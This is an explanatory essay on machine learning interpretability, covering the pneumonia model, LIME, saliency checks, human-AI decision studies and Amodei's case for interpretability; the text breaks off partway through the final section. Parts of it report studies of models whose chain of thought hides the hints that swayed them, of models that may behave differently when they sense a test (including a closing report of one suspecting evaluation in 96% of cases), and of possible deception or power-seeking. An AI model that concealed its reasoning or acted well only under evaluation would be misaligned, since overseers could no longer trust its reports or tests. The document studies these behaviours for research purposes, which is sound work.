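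The trial would probably work even if nobody suspected asthma beforehand, because randomisation tends to balance the two groups on factors nobody has thought of. Seventeen deaths are also far fewer than the 200 extra deaths that would follow if the hospital sent all 5,000 patients home. But the Pittsburgh team learned of the danger by reading a rule, before any patient had gone home because of that rule.

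A trial must be much larger if the endangered group is small. If only 2% of the low-risk patients had asthma, sending everyone home would raise the death rate from 2.06% to 2.46%. The hospital would need about 21,600 patients in each group to detect this reliably, and about 86 asthmatic patients would die unnecessarily during the trial. If doctors already suspected that asthma was the problem, they could detect the danger with about 46 asthmatic patients in each group, although they would probably not be willing to run such a trial. Reading the model can give doctors a reason to suspect asthma.

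A trial can also succeed without revealing the fault. Suppose mild cases do better at home because they avoid hospital infections, and their risk of death falls from 2% to 1%. If 2% of the low-risk patients have asthma, sending everyone home lowers the overall death rate from 2.06% to 1.48%. The trial would correctly show that the model saves lives, even though asthmatic patients died at five times their previous rate. LeCun could fairly reply that the hospital is still better off with the model. But the hospital could save more lives by admitting the asthmatic patients, and the overall result gives it no reason to look for them.

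Reading the model isn't enough either. In the 2017 account, Caruana mentions that the doctors also explained the pattern by saying that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek care sooner. Patients would keep this advantage if the hospital examined them and sent them home, but they would lose the advantage of intensive care. The rule doesn't show how much of the lower risk comes from each. To find out, someone would have to study how patients fared with different care.

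### How many clean trials it takes

Ruling out rare failures takes a great deal of testing, as in the earlier example of the self-driving car, and a short calculation gives the amount. Suppose a hospital wants to show that a model for setting drug doses recommends a fatal dose less than once in 100,000 patients. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the hospital can rule out any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives

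n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. So n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To get below one in 100,000, the hospital needs about 300,000 patients without a single fatal recommendation.

At 100 patients a day, this would take more than eight years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 patients. If the developer retrained the model, the old results might no longer apply. A good model could also easily fail the test. One that makes a fatal recommendation once in 200,000 patients is twice as safe as the hospital requires, but has only a 22% chance of making none in 300,000 patients.

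Published comparisons can be much smaller. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, cite a study in which software had to distinguish returning brain tumours from damage caused by radiation. The software classified 12 of 15 cases correctly, while two specialists classified 7 and 8 correctly. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the software's accuracy runs from about 52% to 96%, and the better specialist's from about 27% to 79%. The result is encouraging, but luck could account for much of the difference.

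The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the model will handle in use. Ten scans of one patient provide less information than scans of ten patients. If the hospital introduces a new drug after testing, none of the trials cover that drug, however many there were. The assumption can also fail if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, as some recent AI models may.

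Testers of models have an advantage over testers of drugs, because they can run a model on 300,000 stored cases within a few minutes. This works well if they can check the model's answer without acting on it, as when a pharmacist already knows the highest safe dose. It doesn't work for the asthmatic patients, because no stored record shows what would have happened to them at home.

Knowing a model's structure can make a few tests much more informative. The lender's linear model with three inputs is defined by only four numbers. Anyone who knows that it is linear can calculate all four from its scores for four suitably chosen applicants, and can then predict its score for everyone else. Four tests of the neural network would reveal little beyond those four scores. The lender would still need repayment records to find out whether either model predicts well, but it wouldn't have to worry about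 the linear model behaving strangely for untested applicants.

However, the rule of three has no equivalent for reading a model. A doctor who studies all 56 terms of the pneumonia model and finds nothing wrong can't calculate the chance of having missed something, whereas someone who has run 300,000 trials without a failure can put a limit on the failure rate, at least for similar cases.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

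Writers on medical AI often make LeCun's comparison with drugs, and *Data over dialogue* (2025) gives several versions. Besides aspirin, the philosopher Alex John London mentions lithium, which doctors have used to stabilise patients' moods for half a century although it is still uncertain how it works. Others cite penicillin, the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), and a common class of antidepressants.

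In a 2019 paper, London argued that medical theories are often incomplete or mistaken, so being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to verify it. A plausible mechanism can easily mislead doctors. For example, doctors used to give some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were associated with sudden death. It took the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to show that two of these drugs were killing people. Of the 755 patients who received a drug, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo.

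London concluded that where accuracy and interpretability conflict in medical AI, accuracy should take priority. *Data over dialogue* points out that this part of the argument assumes a trade-off between the two. In 2018, Caruana still thought that people often had to make such a trade-off. But the comparisons on tabular data suggest that a good readable model usually loses little accuracy, and in those cases London's argument gives a hospital no reason to prefer the black box. The argument is much stronger for medical images, where the most accurate models are opaque.

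In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho accepts the comparison with drugs but draws a milder conclusion. Cho says interpretability is extremely useful, though it may not be necessary for building and deploying machine learning systems. Knowing how a drug works helps doctors predict which patients it will help and under what conditions. Trials are weakest at this kind of prediction because they mainly provide evidence about patients like those who took part.

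The history of aspirin shows that both long use and knowledge of a drug's mechanism can fail to reveal a danger. People had taken aspirin for about eighty years before researchers linked it, around 1980, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. Pharmacologists had worked out an important part of aspirin's mechanism about a decade earlier. Researchers found the link by comparing children who had the syndrome with children who did not.

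Bjerring and Busch raise a different problem with opaque medical AI, which would remain even if the AI were always more accurate than the doctor. They worry that doctors and patients, who are supposed to reach decisions together based on shared information, will have less to discuss if the doctor can't say why the system recommends surgery. Bjerring and Busch assume that medical AI will eventually outperform the best practitioners, and think that doctors would then have an obligation, other things being equal, to follow it. One system for referring patients with eye diseases already had an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists, although the gap narrowed considerably when clinicians could also see the patients' histories and notes.

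Bjerring and Busch consider the response that doctors already make many decisions they can't fully explain, but they think opaque AI differs from ordinary opaque medicine in many cases. That seems right when a recommendation depends on a value judgement. A patient considering lithium mainly needs to know how often it helps and what its side effects are, and trials can provide both. But if a system recommends surgery because its developers chose to maximise years of life, a patient who cares more about staying independent needs to know this, and couldn't learn it from the system's accuracy. The developers could solve much of this problem by having the system report the likely results of each treatment and leaving the choice to the patient. Nobody would need to understand how the system makes its predictions.

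### Other ways to reach the same ends

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is usually a means to something else, and that people who speak of a "black box problem" treat one possible solution as the problem and so overlook others. Her argument also supports the case for testing, because if the aim is to justify relying on a model, a good record may be enough. Most people are justified in trusting a thermometer even if they have no idea how it works.

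A record of past performance is useful only to the extent that it shows errors. Anyone who doubts a thermometer can immediately compare it with another one. A lender can't check whether it was right to refuse applicants unless it approves some applicants at random. Krishnan could reasonably reply that the lender would do better to spend its money on these random approvals than on studying the model's internals.

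Krishnan's approach works less well for goals that nobody has thought of. The odd heart rate curve in the pneumonia model exposed a quirk in how the records coded normal rates. Nobody had set out to check this, so nobody would have chosen a tool for it. Even if interpretability is not the best way to reach any particular goal on a list, it may still be worth having because the list is incomplete. This is an argument for including it among the tools, but it doesn't show that people should refuse to use a model without it.

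### A different standard for machines and people

In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues argued that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. *Deep Learning and the Demand for Interpretability* describes a similar view as very popular among machine learning researchers, who point out that humans are also poor at explaining their decisions.

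People's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, then asked people to explain their choice while holding the face they had rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and otherwise often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. A loan officer's stated reasons for refusing a loan could be just as unreliable.

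Zerilli and colleagues still thought automated decisions should come with the kind of reasons people give one another, in terms of aims and relevant facts. They thought requiring an account of a model's inner workings was usually too demanding. For example, a lender would tell an applicant that their late payments suggested a high risk of default, without describing its network's parameters. The Court of Justice later required something fairly close to this, but also insisted that the explanation describe the procedure the company actually used.

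There are still good reasons to ask more of a model than of a person. If a lender employs 100 loan officers who each handle an equal share of applications, one officer's odd prejudice affects 1% of applicants, but a fault in a model that replaces them all can affect everyone. People also know from experience that others tend to make errors when they are tired or dislike someone, and institutions have appeals and second opinions partly for that reason. Those precautions may not catch the mistake of a classifier that recognises horses from a line of text, because no person would make it.

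In some ways, an opaque model is easier to examine than a person. A regulator can submit the same loan application twice, changing only the applicant's district, and be sure that the model doesn't remember the first one. Nobody could repeat this test thousands of times on a loan officer, as a regulator can on a model. This weakens the complaint that black boxes are uniquely mysterious. It is also a reply to those who complain of a double standard, because it's reasonable to require more checks where they are easier to run.

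### Reliability in use

Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton University, made a more general version of the objection in a 2025 interview with VentureBeat. He thought interpretability was valuable but "neither necessary nor sufficient" to make models behave safely. He also warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people can't responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand its internals. According to the article, people don't evaluate most technologies that way, and reliable performance under real conditions is what matters.

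Passengers and patients judge most technologies by how reliably they work, but engineers and regulators usually have more to go on. People who certify an aeroplane test it in flight, and they also know a great deal about how metal weakens and how engines fail. This knowledge is incomplete, but it helps them decide which parts to test hardest and allows them to trust a new design before it has flown for millions of hours. Engineers and regulators have much less knowledge of this kind about large neural networks, so they have to depend more on how reliably the networks perform in use.

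Kapoor would presumably answer that tests are not the only alternative. He recommended combining interpretability with filters, verifiers and careful design for the people who use a system. A filter checks a model's output before anyone acts on it, and doesn't require examining the model's internals. Kapoor also distinguished a model's capabilities from its power, which depends on how people connect it to the world. A model that can only suggest a dose to a pharmacist has much less power to do harm than one that controls the pump that delivers it.

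The hospital could have made the pneumonia network much safer with a filter that admitted every patient who had a listed condition, such as asthma, whatever risk the network predicted. This would have protected asthmatic patients without the need to interpret the network or send patients home in a trial. The filter wouldn't have helped with the heart rates, because nobody would have thought to list a normal pulse.

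## Whether explanations are true and whether they help

The asthma rule was useful because it described the model correctly and because the doctors who read it knew enough to be alarmed. The case for interpretability assumes that other explanations will inform people in the same way. That assumption can fail if an explanation misdescribes the model, or if people read a correct explanation and make no better decisions than before. Researchers have found many examples of both problems.

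### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of testing, which differ in how close they come to real use:

- In an application-grounded test, the people who would use the explanations do their real task. A lender might give loan officers real applications, with and without explanations, and count the bad decisions they catch.
- In a human-grounded test, ordinary people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one.
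- In a functionally grounded test, nobody takes part. Researchers calculate a formal stand-in for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree.

Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence, but they take up the time of doctors or loan officers. A formal stand-in, such as the depth of a decision tree, takes almost no effort to measure, but it means little until someone has shown that it matches what people can do. Only an experiment can show whether loan officers understand a tree of depth 4 better than a tree of depth 8.

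Two of the simpler tasks are useful for almost any model. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Suppose an officer knows the lender's formula, 0.4 × income in tens of thousands − 0.6 × late payments, with a pass mark of 0.5. For an applicant with an income of 50,000 and two late payments, the officer should calculate a score of 0.8 and predict approval. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would change it.

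People can often guess a model's output without any explanation, so a fair test measures how much the explanation improves their guesses. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this by comparing predictions made before and after the explanation is shown.

### How LIME explains one prediction

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. A readable model is its own explanation, so the question arises mainly for post-hoc methods. One of the best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It imitates a black box near a single case with a small linear model. To explain why a classifier calls a product review positive, it works as follows:

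1. It treats each word in the review as something that can be present (1) or absent (0).
2. It makes thousands of copies of the review, deleting a random selection of words from each.
3. It runs the black box on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original review and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as copies become less similar.
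5. It picks a few words, ten in the researchers' tests, and finds the linear model on those words that minimises the sum of weight × (black box's output − linear model's output)².

The linear model's weights are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

An invented two-word review shows what can go wrong:

| Words left in the review | Black box's probability that it is positive |
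|---|---|
| not good | 0.1 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not | 0.3 |
| (neither) | 0.5 |

Suppose the linear model has a baseline and a weight for each word. If all four versions count equally, "not" gets a weight of −0.5 and "good" gets +0.1. If σ is so small that the version with neither word hardly counts, the weights are −0.8 and −0.2. So the choice of σ determines whether "good" appears to count for or against the review. Both sets of weights are calculated correctly, but the black box responds to the two words in combination, and no pair of weights can describe that.

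Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this limit and suggested reporting how well the linear model fits. In the example with equal weights, the linear model gives the full review a probability of 0.25 and the black box gives 0.1, a gap that ought to make a reader cautious. They also pointed out that no set of patches can explain a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro".

The random deletions are another source of error. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the uncertainty from sampling is too large to ignore, although Ribeiro and colleagues thought that weighting the copies made LIME fairly robust to this error.

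To measure faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues needed models whose reasons they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. This is a good result, but models that simple can be understood without LIME. Finding the right words also doesn't guarantee the right weights, as the phrase "not good" shows.

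### Saliency maps that ignore the model

To make a saliency map, a program runs an image through a network and takes the score S for one class, such as "bird". It then calculates the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ, which is how fast S would change if pixel i changed slightly, and shows pixels with large gradients as bright. The calculation is much like the one that trains the network, so it is quick.

A plain gradient can miss a patch that the score depends on. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as a patch gets brighter, levels off at a brightness of 1, and the patch in the picture has a brightness of 2. Changing the brightness slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0 and the map leaves the patch dark, even though the patch is responsible for the whole score. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the total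 change in the pixel. Here the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the method credits the patch with 0.5 × 2 = 1, the whole score. Guided backpropagation, another variant, discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

People had often judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer, Kim and colleagues (2018) applied a stricter standard, that a map showing what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. In another, they trained the same kind of network on shuffled labels. This network memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images.

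Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed when the higher layers were randomised, although, according to a later correction, randomising the lower layers does distort them. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after much of the network was randomised, but the map no longer marked the same pixels as raising or lowering the score.

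Adebayo and colleagues also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. A doctor could therefore be reassured by a map that follows the outline of a tumour, even though it would look much the same if most of the network had learned nothing.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results depend on the task. If a picture contains only one object, the maps from a trained network and a random one may both show that object because there is little else to highlight. When the researchers built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. This is a fair defence of the method on those images, but it doesn't help a doctor whose scans are more like the images in the original test.

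Passing a sanity check doesn't prove much. A program that drew random dots calculated from the network's weights would pass, since the dots would move whenever the weights changed. The check is good for rejecting methods, and researchers still use it for that. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps from a new kind of image classifier.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) finds that the problem extends well beyond images. The faithfulness of methods that rank a model's inputs by importance depends on the task and the model, and some theoretical results suggest that no such method can be faithful everywhere. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the problem to training, which rewards a model only for its predictions. A post-hoc explanation may still be faithful, but training does not guarantee it.

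### Whether stated reasoning produced the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Writing the reasoning first doesn't show that it caused the answer, even though the text looks like a record of how the model got there. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a simple test that cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and asks the model for its answer at that point. If the answer stops changing after the first sentence, the remaining sentences probably did not produce it.

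In a different test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. An earlier study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the average was 53.9%. Training method predicted a model's rate better than size did.

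These figures depend partly on the scoring method. When Young scored the same cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. Small differences between models are therefore meaningless, but the worst models are unfaithful even allowing for this variation.

It also matters which text people read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) separates the reasoning from the final answer that a user normally sees:

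| Where the text mentioned the hint | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would therefore have found the hint in about a third of cases, while someone who also read the reasoning would have found it in nearly nine out of ten. The second figure is probably too high, because the researchers searched for keywords, and a text can mention a hint while dismissing it.

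*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports similar behaviour on ordinary questions, without planted hints. Leading models of the time often seemed to favour an answer because of how the question was set up, then gave reasoning that supported it without mentioning the bias.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. In the study, one model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will answer for a slightly different patient. The explanations improved these predictions for every model tested.

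The two sets of results are compatible. Explanations that mentioned an applicant's late payments but not a penalty for their district would help people predict many of a lender's decisions while still concealing the penalty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that existing tests tie faithfulness to particular tasks, so a good result on one test doesn't establish faithfulness in general.

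### Finding a bad model

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if nobody learns from it. Ribeiro and colleagues reported some of the most encouraging evidence that people do learn from explanations. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94.0% of held-out posts. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%.

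A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored only 88.6% on the held-out posts but 69.0% on the web pages. The test score therefore ranked the worse classifier higher. People with no training in machine learning compared LIME's explanations of how each version classified a few posts, and most chose the better version. Others spent about 11 minutes in total deleting words that looked irrelevant, and classifiers retrained without those words did much better on the web pages.

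In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood in snow, and no husky did. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

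This supports the premise that people who understand a model can notice where its formal target differs from the real aim. But the researchers knew about the fault beforehand, and anyone can recognise snow in a picture. The students also saw only a bad classifier, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations would have made them distrust a good one.

### Apartment prices and too much information

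People who use a model every day, by contrast, have to decide about one case at a time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied such decisions in four experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Some saw the model's weights and some saw only its predictions. The versions gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

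In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, which is the forward simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim had described. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed the predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, even though following them would have improved their estimates. On typical apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but worse than the model alone.

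The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who could see the weights could have spotted the problem from them, but on average they corrected the price less than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

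Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment's combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. These participants corrected the price more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the weights also did no harm in the third experiment, where participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. The harm therefore seems avoidable, but even in these versions, the weights gave people no clear advantage in correcting the mistake.

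The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and a doctor might do better with a medical model. The study also offers a little evidence in favour of transparency. The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the weights where the model would go wrong, which they said would have been harder with a black box. Reading the model helped them find a fault, although it didn't help the participants price apartments.

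### People and AI deciding together

Earlier studies had often found that explanations improved people's decisions, but many compared people who had an AI's help with people who had none. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, also pointed out that the AI alone could be more accurate than people using it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people who saw the AI's answers with explanations 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%, so people would have done best to agree with the AI every time.

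Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short argument for the law questions. Ribeiro was one of the researchers, and they used LIME to choose many of the highlighted words.

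On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence figure, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its recommended answer. Explanations written by a person, which Doshi-Velez and Kim regarded as an important comparison, were not significantly better than LIME's.

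The reason seems to be that an explanation made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 84% of cases, as it was for the reviews. If explanations raise people's accuracy by 2 points in those cases and lower it by 10 points in the other 16%, the gain is about 0.84 × 2 = 1.7 points and the loss is about 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points. Average accuracy barely changes, but people become worse at catching the AI's mistakes, and catching them is usually why an institution keeps a person involved. For the book reviews, however, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues thought this might be because most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious.

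More recent work has produced similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people whose AI had given a wrong answer were right 33.67% of the time both before and after they saw its explanation.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests that explanations are more likely to help when they contain something people don't already know. It reanalyses two earlier studies and finds that explanations reliably helped people to detect deceptive text, but not to judge whether a text was positive, where the explanations added little to what people already knew. The asthma rule fits this pattern because it revealed something about the records that doctors couldn't have learned from examining a patient.

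### What the studies show together

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 27 articles about tasks in which people sort cases into classes. To compare different tasks, it divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within a group.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
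|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against AI without explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit evidently comes from the AI, not the explanations. People's scores on the beer reviews had a spread of about 5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would raise them by about half a point. The better studies found an even smaller effect, and their result is compatible with no effect.

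An effect this small also helps explain why researchers have disagreed, since one study can easily find a benefit and the next find harm when the true effect is close to zero. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, whereas Bansal and colleagues had about 100.

No type of explanation was clearly better than the others. Explanations that showed which inputs mattered had an effect of 0.11, and counterfactual explanations had an effect of −0.02, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Doshi-Velez and Kim had hoped that researchers would collect results for many tasks and methods and learn which methods suited which tasks. Haag's findings suggest that the type of explanation alone won't be enough to predict this.

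The analysis measures only how accurately people decide when given an explanation. It doesn't cover whether an inspector can find a fault in a model or an applicant can contest a refusal.

### Explanations tuned to please

Lipton warned in 2016 against accepting post-hoc explanations uncritically, especially when developers optimise them to satisfy people's subjective demands. Developers might then produce plausible but misleading explanations, intentionally or not. Lipton compared this to hiring and university admissions, where attributing decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

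This could happen without any dishonest intent. Suppose the lender that penalises one district tries two explanations for its refusals, one about late payments and one about the district, and keeps whichever leads to fewer complaints. If applicants object more to the second, the lender will keep the first and never mention the penalty.

There is some evidence that persuasive explanations lead to worse decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also saw neutral explanations, but lower among those who saw explanations designed to persuade. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

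The usual reply is that this is an argument against bad explanations, not against trying to understand models. Developers could choose explanations for their faithfulness instead of their appeal. Rudin goes further and prefers transparent models, because a model that people can read needs no separate explanation that might be false.

This is a good answer to Lipton, who never rejected the aim, but a weaker one to the apartment experiments. The weights shown in those experiments were the model itself, so they were perfectly faithful, and nobody had tuned them to please people. Participants who saw the weights still corrected the model's worst mistake less than those who didn't.

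### Whether to require explanations before deployment

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) states the common view that when the stakes are high, people should explain a model before deploying it, to reduce the risk that it fails. The evidence supports this view better for an inspector looking for faults than for a loan officer who sees an explanation with every case. If a regulator made lenders attach an explanation to each of a model's recommendations, loan officers would probably become little or no more accurate, and might accept more of the model's mistakes.

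A more useful rule would require the lender to show that its explanations serve their stated purpose. The lender could first check that the explanations change when it randomises the model. It could then give some inspectors a model with a planted fault and others a sound model, and compare how often each group rejects its model with and without explanations. If explanations helped as much as they did with the huskies, about 40 inspectors in each group would be enough to detect the benefit with the faulty model. A large lender could afford this test, but inspectors who find a planted fault might still miss one that nobody had thought of.

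The reasons a lender must give its applicants also have to be true. LIME's weights are a riskier basis for those reasons than counterfactuals, because changing the kernel width σ can turn a reason against an applicant into a reason in their favour.

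## The same argument applied to the most capable AI models

The models discussed so far do one job each, such as scoring loan applications or predicting deaths. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei made a similar argument about general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out tasks for a user. Developers choose the data and the training method, but not the steps a model follows to summarise a document. Amodei admitted that the people who build these models can't say precisely why a model picks one word over another.

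His central argument has four parts:

1. AI models are becoming more capable faster than researchers are learning how they work.
2. Training could give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power, and nobody can rule this out from the model's behaviour alone.
3. People could find such a tendency by examining the model's internal workings.
4. So people should learn to do this before models become overwhelmingly powerful.

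In a November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues agree that understanding has fallen behind. They call this the interpretability gap and warn that it could widen as models grow.

The claim about deception is more controversial. Amodei compared trying to detect deception by talking to a model to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is plainly unreliable. He conceded that, although models had lied in experiments that pushed them to do so in a somewhat artificial way, in 2025 he knew of no solid evidence of a model deceiving people to gain power in real use. He sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with people who found them laughable.

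He said there was no evidence of deception because nobody could see inside the models well enough to catch it. A sceptic could fairly answer that there would also be no evidence if the models weren't deceptive. This is a good reason to study the models' internals, which could help settle the question whichever side is right.

Some of Amodei's other reasons were closer to those given in 2016. He noted that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain, and that biologists may learn little from an accurate prediction about a protein if they can't understand the pattern behind it. He also hoped that researchers who could see what dangerous knowledge a model had might be able to block jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

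### Power instead of prevalence

In the earlier argument, understanding a model became urgent once many institutions relied on it. Amodei worried instead about how powerful a model is. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and said of such systems that it is "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Such a system might do great harm even if only one company used it.

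A lender can reasonably use its model for a tenth of its applications and watch for mistakes. Such limited use is safe only if people notice the mistakes in time and can undo them. It is a weaker safeguard for a very capable and deceptive model, which might hide its mistakes or do something irreversible during the trial.

Amodei also distrusted tests because a model might behave well only when someone is testing it. LeCun's advice to test more carefully is a weak answer to that problem, though it is a good one for the pneumonia model. That model's asthma fault wasn't hidden, so a trial that sent patients home would probably have exposed it.

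Developers cannot follow Rudin's advice for tables of data and choose a transparent model, because no transparent model performs nearly as well on language. They have to train an opaque model first and try to understand it afterwards. Amodei's case therefore depends heavily on whether the methods for explaining a trained model accurately reflect how it works, and many earlier methods did not.

Amodei did not say that companies should wait. He thought nobody could stop progress in AI, though people could influence the order in which things happened, and he described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of the models. To help interpretability win, he wanted more researchers to work on it and governments to make companies disclose their safety practices. He also wanted limits on chip exports to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of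 which they might spend on interpretability. He opposed legally requiring companies to examine their models' internals, at least for now, because it wasn't clear what such a law should require.

This is hard to reconcile with the strength of Amodei's conclusion. If it is unacceptable to rely on such systems without understanding them, a company that fails to understand them in time should not deploy them. But he doubted that even companies in democratic countries could slow down together. His own company sells these models, and he said it would also try to make interpretability a commercial advantage.

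Amodei's timetable was also tight. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The two targets differ somewhat, since a method could find most problems in the models of 2027 and still fail on more advanced ones. But by Amodei's estimates, the "country of geniuses" could arrive several years before there is a reliable way to examine it.

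### Models that suspect a test

There is now some evidence that models can suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as people intend.

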